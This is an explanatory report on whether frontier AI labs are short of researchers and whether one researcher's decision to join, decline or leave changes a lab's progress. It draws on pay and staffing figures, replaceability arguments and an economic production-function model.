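# Scarce researchers at AI labs and whether one person's career choice changes outcomes

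## The claim that labs are short of researchers, and the choices it bears on

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They need compute, the processing power used to run experiments and to train and serve models, and people who know how to use it to make better models. Many in and around the industry believe that these people are scarcer than compute. If so, a researcher who turns down a job at a lab, or leaves one, may slow the lab down or change what it does. The usual reply is that someone else would take the job and do much the same work. Both positions depend on factual claims about hiring, research and how companies behave, and people who urge researchers to quit the labs rely on those claims as much as people who urge them to join.

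### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the claim is that a few hundred people set the pace of AI. Eight sources told Reuters, in a 2025 report that Gulf Times carried, that the elite group numbers anywhere from a few dozen to about a thousand. These figures reflect a belief that a very small number of researchers did an outsized share of the work on large language models, and that their presence could decide whether a new model succeeds. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, venture capitalist Roy Bahat says an accomplished technologist once told him that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat adds that the number has since grown. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese market for AI researchers, a headhunter estimates that 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining run, the long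 first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

These are guesses by people in the field, who are not all counting the same thing. Someone who can run a large training job may never have an original idea about how to improve one.

The weak form is that more skilled staff would speed a lab up, whether or not they are rare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved from the strong form to something much closer to the weak one within a single television interview (Ma, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, 2025). He first described the industry's bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. He then said that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of people able to do such work, that there might be hundreds of thousands worldwide, and that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names".

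Under the strong form, the decisions of a few hundred people have large effects and almost nobody else's do. Most researchers who get an offer from a frontier lab are not on any headhunter's list of 200, so for them the strong form is, if anything, a reason to think their choice matters little. Under the weak form, each of them makes some difference, probably a modest one. The estimate of 100 people therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary research engineer's resignation would hurt her lab.

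### Who makes the claim

Most people who make the claim have a stake in it. Lab executives need to justify enormous pay offers. They can also have reasons to downplay scarcity. For example, when Altman spoke of hundreds of thousands of capable people, Meta had recently been trying to hire away his staff.

Investors also have a stake in the claim that researchers are scarce. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a partner at a venture capital firm wrote that talent had become the new bottleneck now that compute was more abundant. The essay names several newer labs, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, that present their people as their main advantage over richer rivals. A young lab with few chips has little else to present. According to the Reuters report, Thinking Machines was close to completing a record first funding round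 based on its team, with no product on the market.

Bahat wants lab employees to use their scarcity to influence their employers, and his case is stronger the scarcer they are. Competition between countries is another reason to count researchers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang treat the rivalry between American and Chinese models as essentially a proxy competition for talent.

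The claim also matters to people deciding whether to take these jobs, and to those who advise them. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and regards an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) infers from high salaries and fast hiring that talent is a "substantial bottleneck" for the labs. It offers this partly as a warning, because a person who relieves a bottleneck in harmful work does more harm.

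So people who want quite different things agree on at least the weak form of the claim. Their agreement is some evidence for it, but less than if they had reached the view separately, because Bahat, Sequoia's partner and 80,000 Hours all point to how much the labs pay.

### What it means to be short of researchers

A lab is talent-constrained when spending more on skilled researchers would speed up its progress more than spending a similar amount on anything else. The comparison is marginal, so it concerns the next unit of spending rather than the whole budget. Suppose a lab has $50 million left to spend, and its next model would arrive two weeks sooner if it hired researchers but only one week sooner if it bought chips. That lab is talent-constrained, even if it already spends ten times as much on chips as on salaries.

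80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* gives a related definition, written with non-profits in mind. An organisation is talent-constrained when someone able to take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. Frontier labs do not rely on donations, but the comparison is again between a person and a sum of money.

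The imaginary lab is also short of compute, since more chips would still bring its model forward by a week. An organisation can be short of several things at once, to different degrees. Researchers and compute also tend to make each other more useful, because a new idea about training helps little until somebody has the compute to test it. Noam Brown, a researcher behind OpenAI's advances in mathematical and scientific reasoning, had better financial offers when he joined the company in 2023, but he told Reuters that he chose it because it would put both people and compute behind the work he cared about. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how far compute can substitute for researchers.

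A rich lab can't end a shortage of researchers just by spending more. One reason is that a doctorate takes years. Another is that a pay rise for a newcomer can spread to everyone else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent to attract an eleventh. If each earned $100,000 before, the wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the additional person costs $210,000, about twice the old salary. An employer can avoid some of this by paying stars on a separate scale, but that causes resentment.

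A lab can also be short of researchers while receiving many applications. It usually lacks people with a particular skill, such as running a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and the more specialised the skill, the fewer applicants have it. 80,000 Hours estimates that employers usually hire 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent. For this reason Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, prefers to ask which kinds of people are scarce, as he explains in its interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*.

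This kind of shortage can end quickly. Mathematicians and physicists have been moving into AI, and some researchers expect the systems they build to take over part of their work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that these researchers think they have less and less time left in which their expertise will command a premium.

### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

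Even if a lab is short of researchers, losing one of them may not mean losing all the work she would have done. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she makes a choice and what would have happened otherwise. Her replaceability is how much of the same work someone else would do if she did not.

In a standard illustration from *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, who could take a charity job in which she would save ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity hires the next candidate, who is slightly less efficient and saves nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to morally controversial jobs. If Sophie declines to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, someone else will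 take the post, and the carbon dioxide will probably enter the air anyway.

The result depends on the figure of nine for the next candidate. The difference would be ten if the charity could find nobody else, and might be five if the next candidate were much weaker. The calculation also leaves out what the next candidate does if Sophie takes the job. That person goes to work somewhere else, perhaps displacing a third. Todd (2012) argued in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a proper analysis has to follow this chain of replacements.

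80,000 Hours popularised the replaceability argument in its early days but later withdrew the simplest version of it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero. It still held that true impact is less than it appears. How much less is very hard to know, because the employer may fail to hire someone else at the same salary, or the top candidate may be far better than the runner-up. The organisation said it had always considered the matter highly uncertain but had sometimes put the argument too simply.

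### One offer, four choices and two outcomes

An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. Ruth is 31, has a doctorate in machine learning and works in a university group on methods that stop large training runs from failing partway through. A frontier lab has offered her a job on its pretraining team. Her colleagues think highly of her, but she is not a star researcher. She believes that powerful AI could do great harm and is not sure that the lab would prevent it. She does not know who came second in the hiring round.

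The job is capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. The lab also employs people to do safety work, which mainly aims to reduce the harm those systems could do, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities. The two kinds of work can overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps developers control models, but it also made the models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field.

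If Ruth declines the offer, the university keeps her, which is itself an effect of her choice. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) is by academics who made the same choice. It warns that as labs draw professors and students away, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build.

She could also quit the field, now or after some years at the lab. A trading firm would probably hire her. *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*, in The Business Times, describes such firms competing with AI companies for the same scientists. Unlike declining one offer, quitting the field removes her from the pool that every lab hires from. Leaving a job can also hurt the employer more than refusing it would have, because the employer has to hire again, with the delays and risks that involves.

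A researcher who joins a lab may later move to a rival, as many do. In July 2026, according to Axios, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. The industry as a whole keeps researchers who make these moves, and it may even gain from them. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks one way innovations could spread is through researchers moving from labs with a lot of compute to labs with less.

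Or she could ask the lab for a safety post. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the written specification of how it should behave. Carlsmith (2025) explains his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, even allowing for its part in worsening the race between labs. But he did not regard the company's overall effect as decisive, as long as his own work there would do good. He also granted that Anthropic was already absorbing a worrying share of the people who care about AI safety, and that a salary and equity might distort his judgement.

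These choices can affect both how fast AI advances and how companies build and use it, and the two don't always change together. If Ruth declines, the pretraining team may work a little more slowly, but the lab will also lack an employee who might have objected to a careless release. If she moves to a more careful rival, overall progress may stay the same while the careful company gains on its competitors. Slower research also isn't always safer. 80,000 Hours notes that if compute keeps growing while research lags, progress could later come in a sudden, more dangerous rush, though it still regards acceleration as a strong reason against most jobs at the labs.

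Friends who hear about the offer give Ruth two opposite arguments. "Someone will fill your place" means the lab will hire the runner-up, who will do nearly the same work, so refusing would change almost nothing. "They cannot fill it" means people with her skills are so scarce that the lab would go without her work or get a noticeably worse version of it.

Either argument applies to the safety job as much as to the pretraining job. If a runner-up would do almost everything Ruth could do in pretraining, perhaps a runner-up would do the same in safety, and her joining would add little there. To consider herself replaceable in only one of the jobs, she would need some reason to think the candidates for the two jobs differ. 80,000 Hours offers one: safety roles can be very hard to fill because they require a thorough understanding of the risks as well as technical skill.

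## How scarce frontier researchers are, and what their pay shows

Whether a lab could easily replace Ruth depends on how many other people have her skills and how quickly more could acquire them. Employers in any booming industry complain of shortages, so economists look for other evidence. In a real shortage, pay for the job should rise faster than pay elsewhere, and vacancies should stay open for a long time even at the higher pay. The number of people able to do the job should also respond slowly to the higher pay, because otherwise newcomers would soon end the shortage.

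These signs can mislead, because pay can jump when a company's shares soar and a post can stay open because the employer is picky. Many figures on "AI talent" also mix different kinds of worker. A great many AI engineers can build a customer-service tool on top of an existing model, but frontier labs recruit from a much smaller group of people who can improve the model itself.

### What frontier labs pay

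Company documents made public in October 2026 give the firmest figures, although they do not separate researchers from other staff. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on staff that year, or about £2.3 million for each of its 110 employees.

OpenAI spent about £87 million on wages and £168 million on share awards for its London staff, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). The share figure is an accounting cost, and because OpenAI is not listed on a stock market, staff can sell their shares only at special sales to investors, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains. Staff therefore did not take home the average of £2.3 million each. The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, who presumably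 earn less than the average, Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) notes, so the leading researchers there earn more.

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel between July and September 2026, according to its registration statement, the document a company files with the American regulator before it sells shares to the public. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* divides this by about 5,300 employees to get $322,000 each for the quarter, but warns that this figure probably far exceeds an average worker's pay because it includes payroll taxes and benefits.

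But the same figure leaves out the restricted stock units Anthropic grants its staff, which are promises to hand over shares once certain conditions are met. One condition was the stock market listing, so Anthropic recorded no cost for them until then, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A French account, *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, puts the charge on the day of the listing at $8.2 billion, with another $24.1 billion to follow over about two years. Divided among 5,300 people, the total is roughly $6 million each.

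Press reports and recruiters' data fill some of the gaps. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes headcounts from the same filing. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) covers pay at the top of the Chinese market. The Chinese commentary *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) cites counts of researchers' moves from the data provider People in AI. A company risks prosecution if it misstates a figure in a filing, but the sources of the other numbers face no comparable penalty.

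| What it measures | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | About 940 at the end of 2024; 5,300 on 30 September 2026 | Company filing, via International Business Times UK |
| OpenAI, all staff | About 4,000, date of count unclear | Press report, Infobae |
| OpenAI's British subsidiary, average staff | 55 in 2024; 110 in 2025 | Company accounts, via Világgazdaság |
| Anthropic, personnel cost per employee | $322,000 for the third quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it stock | Company filing, with TechRadar's arithmetic |
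| Most senior researchers' pay | Above $10 million a year in some cases | Press report, Infobae |
| Elite specialists in China | Up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year | Press report, ChinaTechNews |
| Meta, research scientists over one year | 778 joined, 785 left | Data provider, via 宁明亮Seerning |
| Anthropic, researchers' median time at the company | 0.8 years | Data provider, via 宁明亮Seerning |

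Google and Meta report staff numbers for the whole company, so their filings do not show how many people work in their AI labs.

Pay at the top has clearly risen faster than pay in general. Infobae reports that the most senior researchers earn 50 per cent more than in 2022. Total packages seem to have grown much faster. The average package at OpenAI's British subsidiary rose from about $1.47 million to $3.1 million in a single year, though part of a rise like this can come from shares gaining value rather than from a decision to pay people more.

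Ordinary AI engineers also get generous offers, though much smaller ones than frontier researchers get. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that a startup called Serval offers new engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday as it tries to fill 100 posts. The gap suggests that frontier researchers are much scarcer, though it also reflects how much richer the frontier labs are.

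### Whether posts stay empty

Labs do not usually publish how long their research posts stay open, so staff growth is a rough substitute. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so it was able to find people to hire. Many of them work in sales or support, but according to People in AI's count, its number of researchers also grew by about 150 per cent in a year.

Anthropic could perhaps have grown faster. According to Contrary Research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. A vacancy at such a lab may only mean that nobody has yet met its standard. If very few people could meet it, that would be a real shortage, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a preference for small teams.

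Anthropic says in its registration statement that competition for qualified staff is exceptionally intense and has recently increased. But companies use these documents to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The evidence on vacancies is weak, and it is consistent with labs filling most of their posts by offering very high pay.

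### What limits the supply

Universities respond slowly to demand for AI skills. In its *AI Talent Report*, the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers found that American postings for jobs in AI software grew by 31.7 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2 per cent a year and doctorates by only 2.9 per cent. The council warns that postings and degrees are not directly comparable. Most of the postings also had nothing to do with frontier research. Still, a doctorate takes about five years, so students who began one because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, will mostly graduate in 2028 or later.

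Labs do not have to wait for more people to finish doctorates in artificial intelligence, because higher pay can attract people from other backgrounds in months. In 2022 American universities awarded only 205 doctorates classified as artificial intelligence, but 1,484 in computer science and thousands more in fields such as mathematics. The council points out that people with training in machine learning may be working in finance, and that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school.

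Experience with large training runs is harder to buy. A run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that never show up on a university cluster, and people learn to deal with such failures mainly by working on these runs. Few employers can afford runs this large. A recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pretraining.

A lab that wants this experience immediately therefore has to hire people from another lab. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation model unit, over the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, including an infrastructure specialist and the researcher who now heads Tencent's multimodal team. But some newcomers also gain this experience by working on each large run. As labs have grown from hundreds of people to thousands, the number of people with this experience must have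 grown too, which makes the old guess of 100 people less and less plausible.

Immigration rules also restrict hiring by American labs. In 2022, people who were not US citizens earned 59 per cent of AI-relevant doctorates from American universities, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Congress caps the number of H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications. A frontier lab can easily pay the fee but is still subject to the cap. It can get around the cap, for example, by using the uncapped visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which suits established researchers better than new graduates, or by employing people at an office abroad.

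For these reasons, the supply elasticity (the percentage rise in available researchers when pay rises by one per cent) is low for experienced staff over a few months and higher for newcomers over a few years. Ruth is somewhere in between, because she studies why large runs fail but has probably never had to rescue one at a lab's scale.

### A narrow shortage inside a large workforce

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view in 2021. It found little evidence of the general shortage of AI skills that worried American officials and companies. The supply of software developers and data scientists was already responding to demand, and any shortage was probably limited to a few highly specialised jobs, such as research scientist. David Autor, an economist at MIT, said at the time that most AI tools do not take years to master, whereas a country short of surgeons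 must wait five to ten years for more.

Demand has since risen far above its 2021 level, especially for specialised jobs. In China, new PhDs from the best laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities can get packages worth several million yuan a year, a startup founder says in Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*. A headhunter's figures in 宁明亮Seerning's article range from 2 or 3 million yuan for an ordinary PhD from a famous university to 8 or 9 million for the very best, although no employer has confirmed them. If they are roughly right, employers see large differences even among new PhDs.

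AI systems have also begun to do some of the work. According to Mint, Anthropic said in its filing that its Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures may overstate the gain, because the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work and Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool. But if even part of the gain is real, labs should need fewer people whose main skill is writing code, and the shortage should narrow further to people who can decide which experiments are worth running.

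The shortage could also ease if fewer companies competed. Recruiters in China see fewer teams continuing with pretraining, and more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the leading internet firms within a year. Some joined rival labs, but others went to specialised startups or companies in traditional industries.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The best-known evidence for extreme scarcity comes from Meta, which set up a superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang in 2025 and tried to hire its staff from rivals. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees bonuses of $100 million, and that none had accepted so far. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers and said they were cheap compared with the value the company could create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. He said the figure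 combined several kinds of pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning.

All three had a reason to slant their accounts. Altman was trying to keep his staff, Mann's company depends on investors believing that its people are very valuable, and Meta did not want to set a going rate. OpenAI responded by paying people to stay. The French account puts OpenAI's retention bonus at $1.5 million, but Dagens PS gives the same sum as the average share award per OpenAI employee, so someone may have confused the two.

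The offer that came to represent the whole drive was to Andrew Tulloch, an engineer and co-founder of Thinking Machines who had worked at both Meta and OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that he had turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called this description inaccurate and ridiculous. Even as reported, the sum assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch joined Meta that October on undisclosed terms and left in 2026. If those terms were similar to the reported ones, he gave up most of the money by leaving.

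Axios reports that several other recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. By People in AI's count, Meta ended its year with seven fewer research scientists than it started with. Some of the 785 who left may have been laid off rather than resigned. Either way, Meta's spending changed which researchers worked there much more than it changed their number.

### How labs hold on to staff

Labs retain employees mainly through vesting, in which employees earn their shares gradually. Suppose a lab grants Ruth $4 million in stock over four years, in equal yearly parts. If she leaves after one year, she loses $3 million. If the share price has tripled by then, she loses $9 million, so vesting gives employees the strongest reason to stay at the companies that are doing best. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units require four years' service.

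A rival lab can offer to replace the unvested shares a researcher would lose by leaving, so vesting makes poaching more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Some of the money in a signing package only replaces those shares, which helps explain why the packages are so large.

Equity does less to keep staff at a lab once they can sell it. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* explains that most companies bar staff from selling for three to six months after a listing, but Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell up to another 35 per cent after its annual results. By the end of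 September, its staff had $119 billion in paper gains on their options, of which $73 billion had vested. Many of them can now afford to resign for any reason, though together they would forfeit the other $46 billion if they all left at once.

Contracts only partly limit researchers' moves between labs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. English courts enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. No lab benefits from these researchers' work during that time.

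Large companies also hire whole teams by paying a startup to license its technology and offering jobs to its founders and researchers. The startup survives as a separate company. This is quicker than an acquisition and may avoid a merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft paid a startup called Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired most of its staff. Employees who stay behind in such deals may find their stock options worthless. The deals also don't ensure that the people hired will stay for long. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer in 2024, and he left again in 2026.

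When every lab can pay millions, other things decide where people work. Axios lists access to compute, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue one's own technical approach. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* argues that a company's mission is the only recruiting tool it has left, and that nobody can test a recruit's belief in it while pay is so high. Anthropic still tries to, by asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate said he had admitted he would not be happy.

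Few figures exist on how well each lab retains its staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff through their second year, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The estimate predates Meta's recruiting drive. Growth alone would produce Anthropic's median tenure of 0.8 years, even without rapid turnover. If a pool of 100 researchers grows by 150 per cent in a year, at least 150 of the resulting 250 are new, so the median must be under a year even if nobody has left.

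### What high pay does and does not prove

80,000 Hours takes high salaries as a sign that researchers are a bottleneck. A large offer directly shows that the employer expects to be better off by at least that amount if the researcher joins, but not how much she would affect the world.

Much of that benefit may come at a rival's expense. 宁明亮Seerning argues that labs set their bids by how much they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. Suppose a researcher will bring in $10 million a year for whichever of two labs employs her, all of it from customers who would otherwise use the other lab. Each lab should be willing to pay her up to $20 million a year, because hiring her brings in $10 million and prevents a loss of $10 million. Yet customers get the same product wherever she works. In this example, the high bid reflects competition for market share, and AI would advance just as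 fast if she worked for the other lab.

A famous hire can also reassure investors, whom some labs badly need. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). This motive is unlikely to explain an offer to Ruth, because investors wouldn't recognize her name.

An engineer's pay at an AI lab depends heavily on how much compute the lab has, and only partly on how rare she is. Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $100 billion a year, while its personnel cost $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An engineer who improved the use of that compute by 0.1% would save about $100 million a year. The same improvement at a lab with a hundredth of the compute would save about $1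 million.

This explanation is less comforting than the others to a researcher who hopes her work makes no difference, because getting more out of the same chips does speed up her lab. But the gain in this example is only 0.1%, much smaller than the $100 million figure might suggest.

Wealth from shares is an even worse guide to a person's importance to a lab, because it depends heavily on when they joined. When Anthropic listed, its employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of $44 million each. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 600 of them had more than $100 million. Such estimates rest on models, and those from another firm, Sacra, were much lower. Hill's chief executive told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined shortly before the listing. An assistant who joined in 2023 may well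 be richer than a leading scientist who joined in 2026, but that wouldn't mean the lab's progress depended more on the assistant.

Pay can also understate a researcher's impact, because a lab captures only part of the benefit when an idea spreads to other companies and bears only part of any harm its models do. Nor is pay a guide to whether the work is good for the world. Ruth's lab could offer her the same package for the pretraining job and the safety job even if the two had opposite effects.

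## How much a lab's progress depends on its researchers

How much a lab's research would slow without Ruth depends on how much the remaining staff could still do with the lab's compute. The lab's offer to her reflects what she is worth to it in competition with other labs, not the size of that slowdown. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The main inputs to AI research are people and experimental compute, which labs use to try out ideas rather than to train final models or serve customers.

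### Researchers and compute in one formula

One widely used production function is:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is research labour and K is experimental compute. For simplicity, all three equal 1 at the lab's present size, so L = 0.99 means the lab has lost 1 per cent of its researchers. With this scaling, a is the labour share, which is the percentage change in output when labour changes by 1 per cent. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ).

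If σ is high, a lab that loses researchers can make up for much of the loss with compute, for example by testing fifty variants of an idea automatically instead of having someone work out which three are promising. At σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, as each driver needs one lorry, and extra compute is useless without extra researchers. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

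Labs do not publish their labour share, but outsiders can estimate it from what labs spend. A lab that minimises its costs will move money between compute and researchers until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to output. Suppose such a lab spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on compute, and would double its output if it doubled both. Hiring 1 per cent more researchers costs $300,000, or 0.3 per cent of the budget, so it should add about 0.3 per cent to output. So the labour share in the formula equals researchers' share of the lab's spending.

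Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove this in general terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that even a lab that gets the balance wrong reveals what it believes each input is worth. They also cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models.

A labour share of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it may now be too high. Anthropic's yearly commitments, mostly for compute, are more than ten times its recorded personnel costs. That ratio doesn't give the labour share directly, because much of the compute will serve customers and the personnel costs leave out a lot of stock compensation. But the gap is so wide that the share could be as low as 0.1. In that case, a single departure would do about a third of the damage calculated below.

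### One resignation, or half the staff

If 1 per cent of the researchers leave a lab with a labour share of 0.3, and the lab does not replace them, its output falls by about 0.3 per cent whether σ is 0.1 or 2.58. Such a small loss barely changes the ratio of researchers to compute, so it hardly matters how easily one can replace the other. If half the researchers leave, the ratio changes a great deal and σ matters much more.

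| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1% of researchers leave | Half of researchers leave | Number of researchers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Output falls 0.3% | Output falls 16% | Output rises 27% |
| 1 | Output falls 0.3% | Output falls 19% | Output rises 23% |
| 0.1 | Output falls 0.3% | Output falls 43% | Output rises 4% |
| 0 | Output falls 1% | Output falls 50% | No change |

The last row is an exception to the rule about small losses. If each researcher needs exactly one bundle of compute and the lab has exactly one per researcher, losing 1 per cent of the researchers leaves 1 per cent of the compute idle. The exception is very narrow. Even at σ = 0.01 the loss is only about 0.4 per cent, and in practice the remaining researchers would surely find some use for the spare chips.

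The effect of one resignation therefore depends almost entirely on the labour share, but the effect of a walkout depends heavily on σ. The table also shows that a lab can gain little from hiring more researchers and still depend heavily on the ones it has. At σ = 0.1, doubling the research staff raises output by only 4 per cent, but losing half of the staff reduces it by 43 per cent.

If Ruth is an average member of a lab with 1,000 researchers, she supplies 0.1 per cent of its labour. Losing her would reduce its research output by about 0.03 per cent, so a year's research would take less than three hours longer. Such a small effect is compatible with very high pay. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on research and 30 per cent of that goes to its 1,000 researchers, their average pay is $3 million, which is 0.03 per cent of the budget.

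The absence of a star who does the work of 20 average colleagues would delay the lab by about two days. But the formula treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so will most people who have worked in research. The three-hour figure is therefore a better guide to Ruth's importance than to Radford's.

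The same arithmetic gives a larger figure for a small team. In a safety team of 50, Ruth would supply 2 per cent of the labour. If that team's labour share were also 0.3, losing her would reduce its output by about 0.6 per cent, twenty times the percentage for the whole lab. The safety job wouldn't necessarily matter more, because 0.03 per cent of a large programme may do more good or harm than 0.6 per cent of a small one.

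All of these figures assume that the lab leaves the post empty. If it hires a replacement, the loss is smaller.

### Estimating σ from what labs buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They collected figures for OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could set off runaway progress without more compute, but we can also use σ to estimate how badly a lab would suffer if many of its people left.

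In their model, how fast a lab's algorithms improve depends on its research effort, which the lab produces from labour and compute according to the formula above. The model allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so 1 per cent more effort may speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. To the extent this happens, Ruth's departure would delay the lab by less than three hours.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how labs respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. A lab that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly respond at all. In the model, if pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, then compute per employee rises by σ per cent. They estimated this relationship by regression, adjusting for lasting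 differences between the firms, with 27 observations of one firm in one year. (The years they list add up to only 25.)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was σ = 2.58, which means that they are good substitutes. The estimate was this high because compute per employee had grown even faster than the price of compute had fallen relative to researchers' wages.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab had enough compute to run on models close in size to the largest ones. Researchers often need to test ideas at that scale, and the largest models keep growing. If a lab gives each researcher 100 times as much compute, but its biggest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, each researcher can run no more of these experiments than before.

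This reversed the result. Raw compute got cheaper, but each near-frontier experiment needed so much more of it that the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests they could not easily have used people instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other.

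The first version is therefore closer to the truth if researchers can learn most of what they need from small, cheap experiments, and the second is closer if they must keep testing at nearly full scale.

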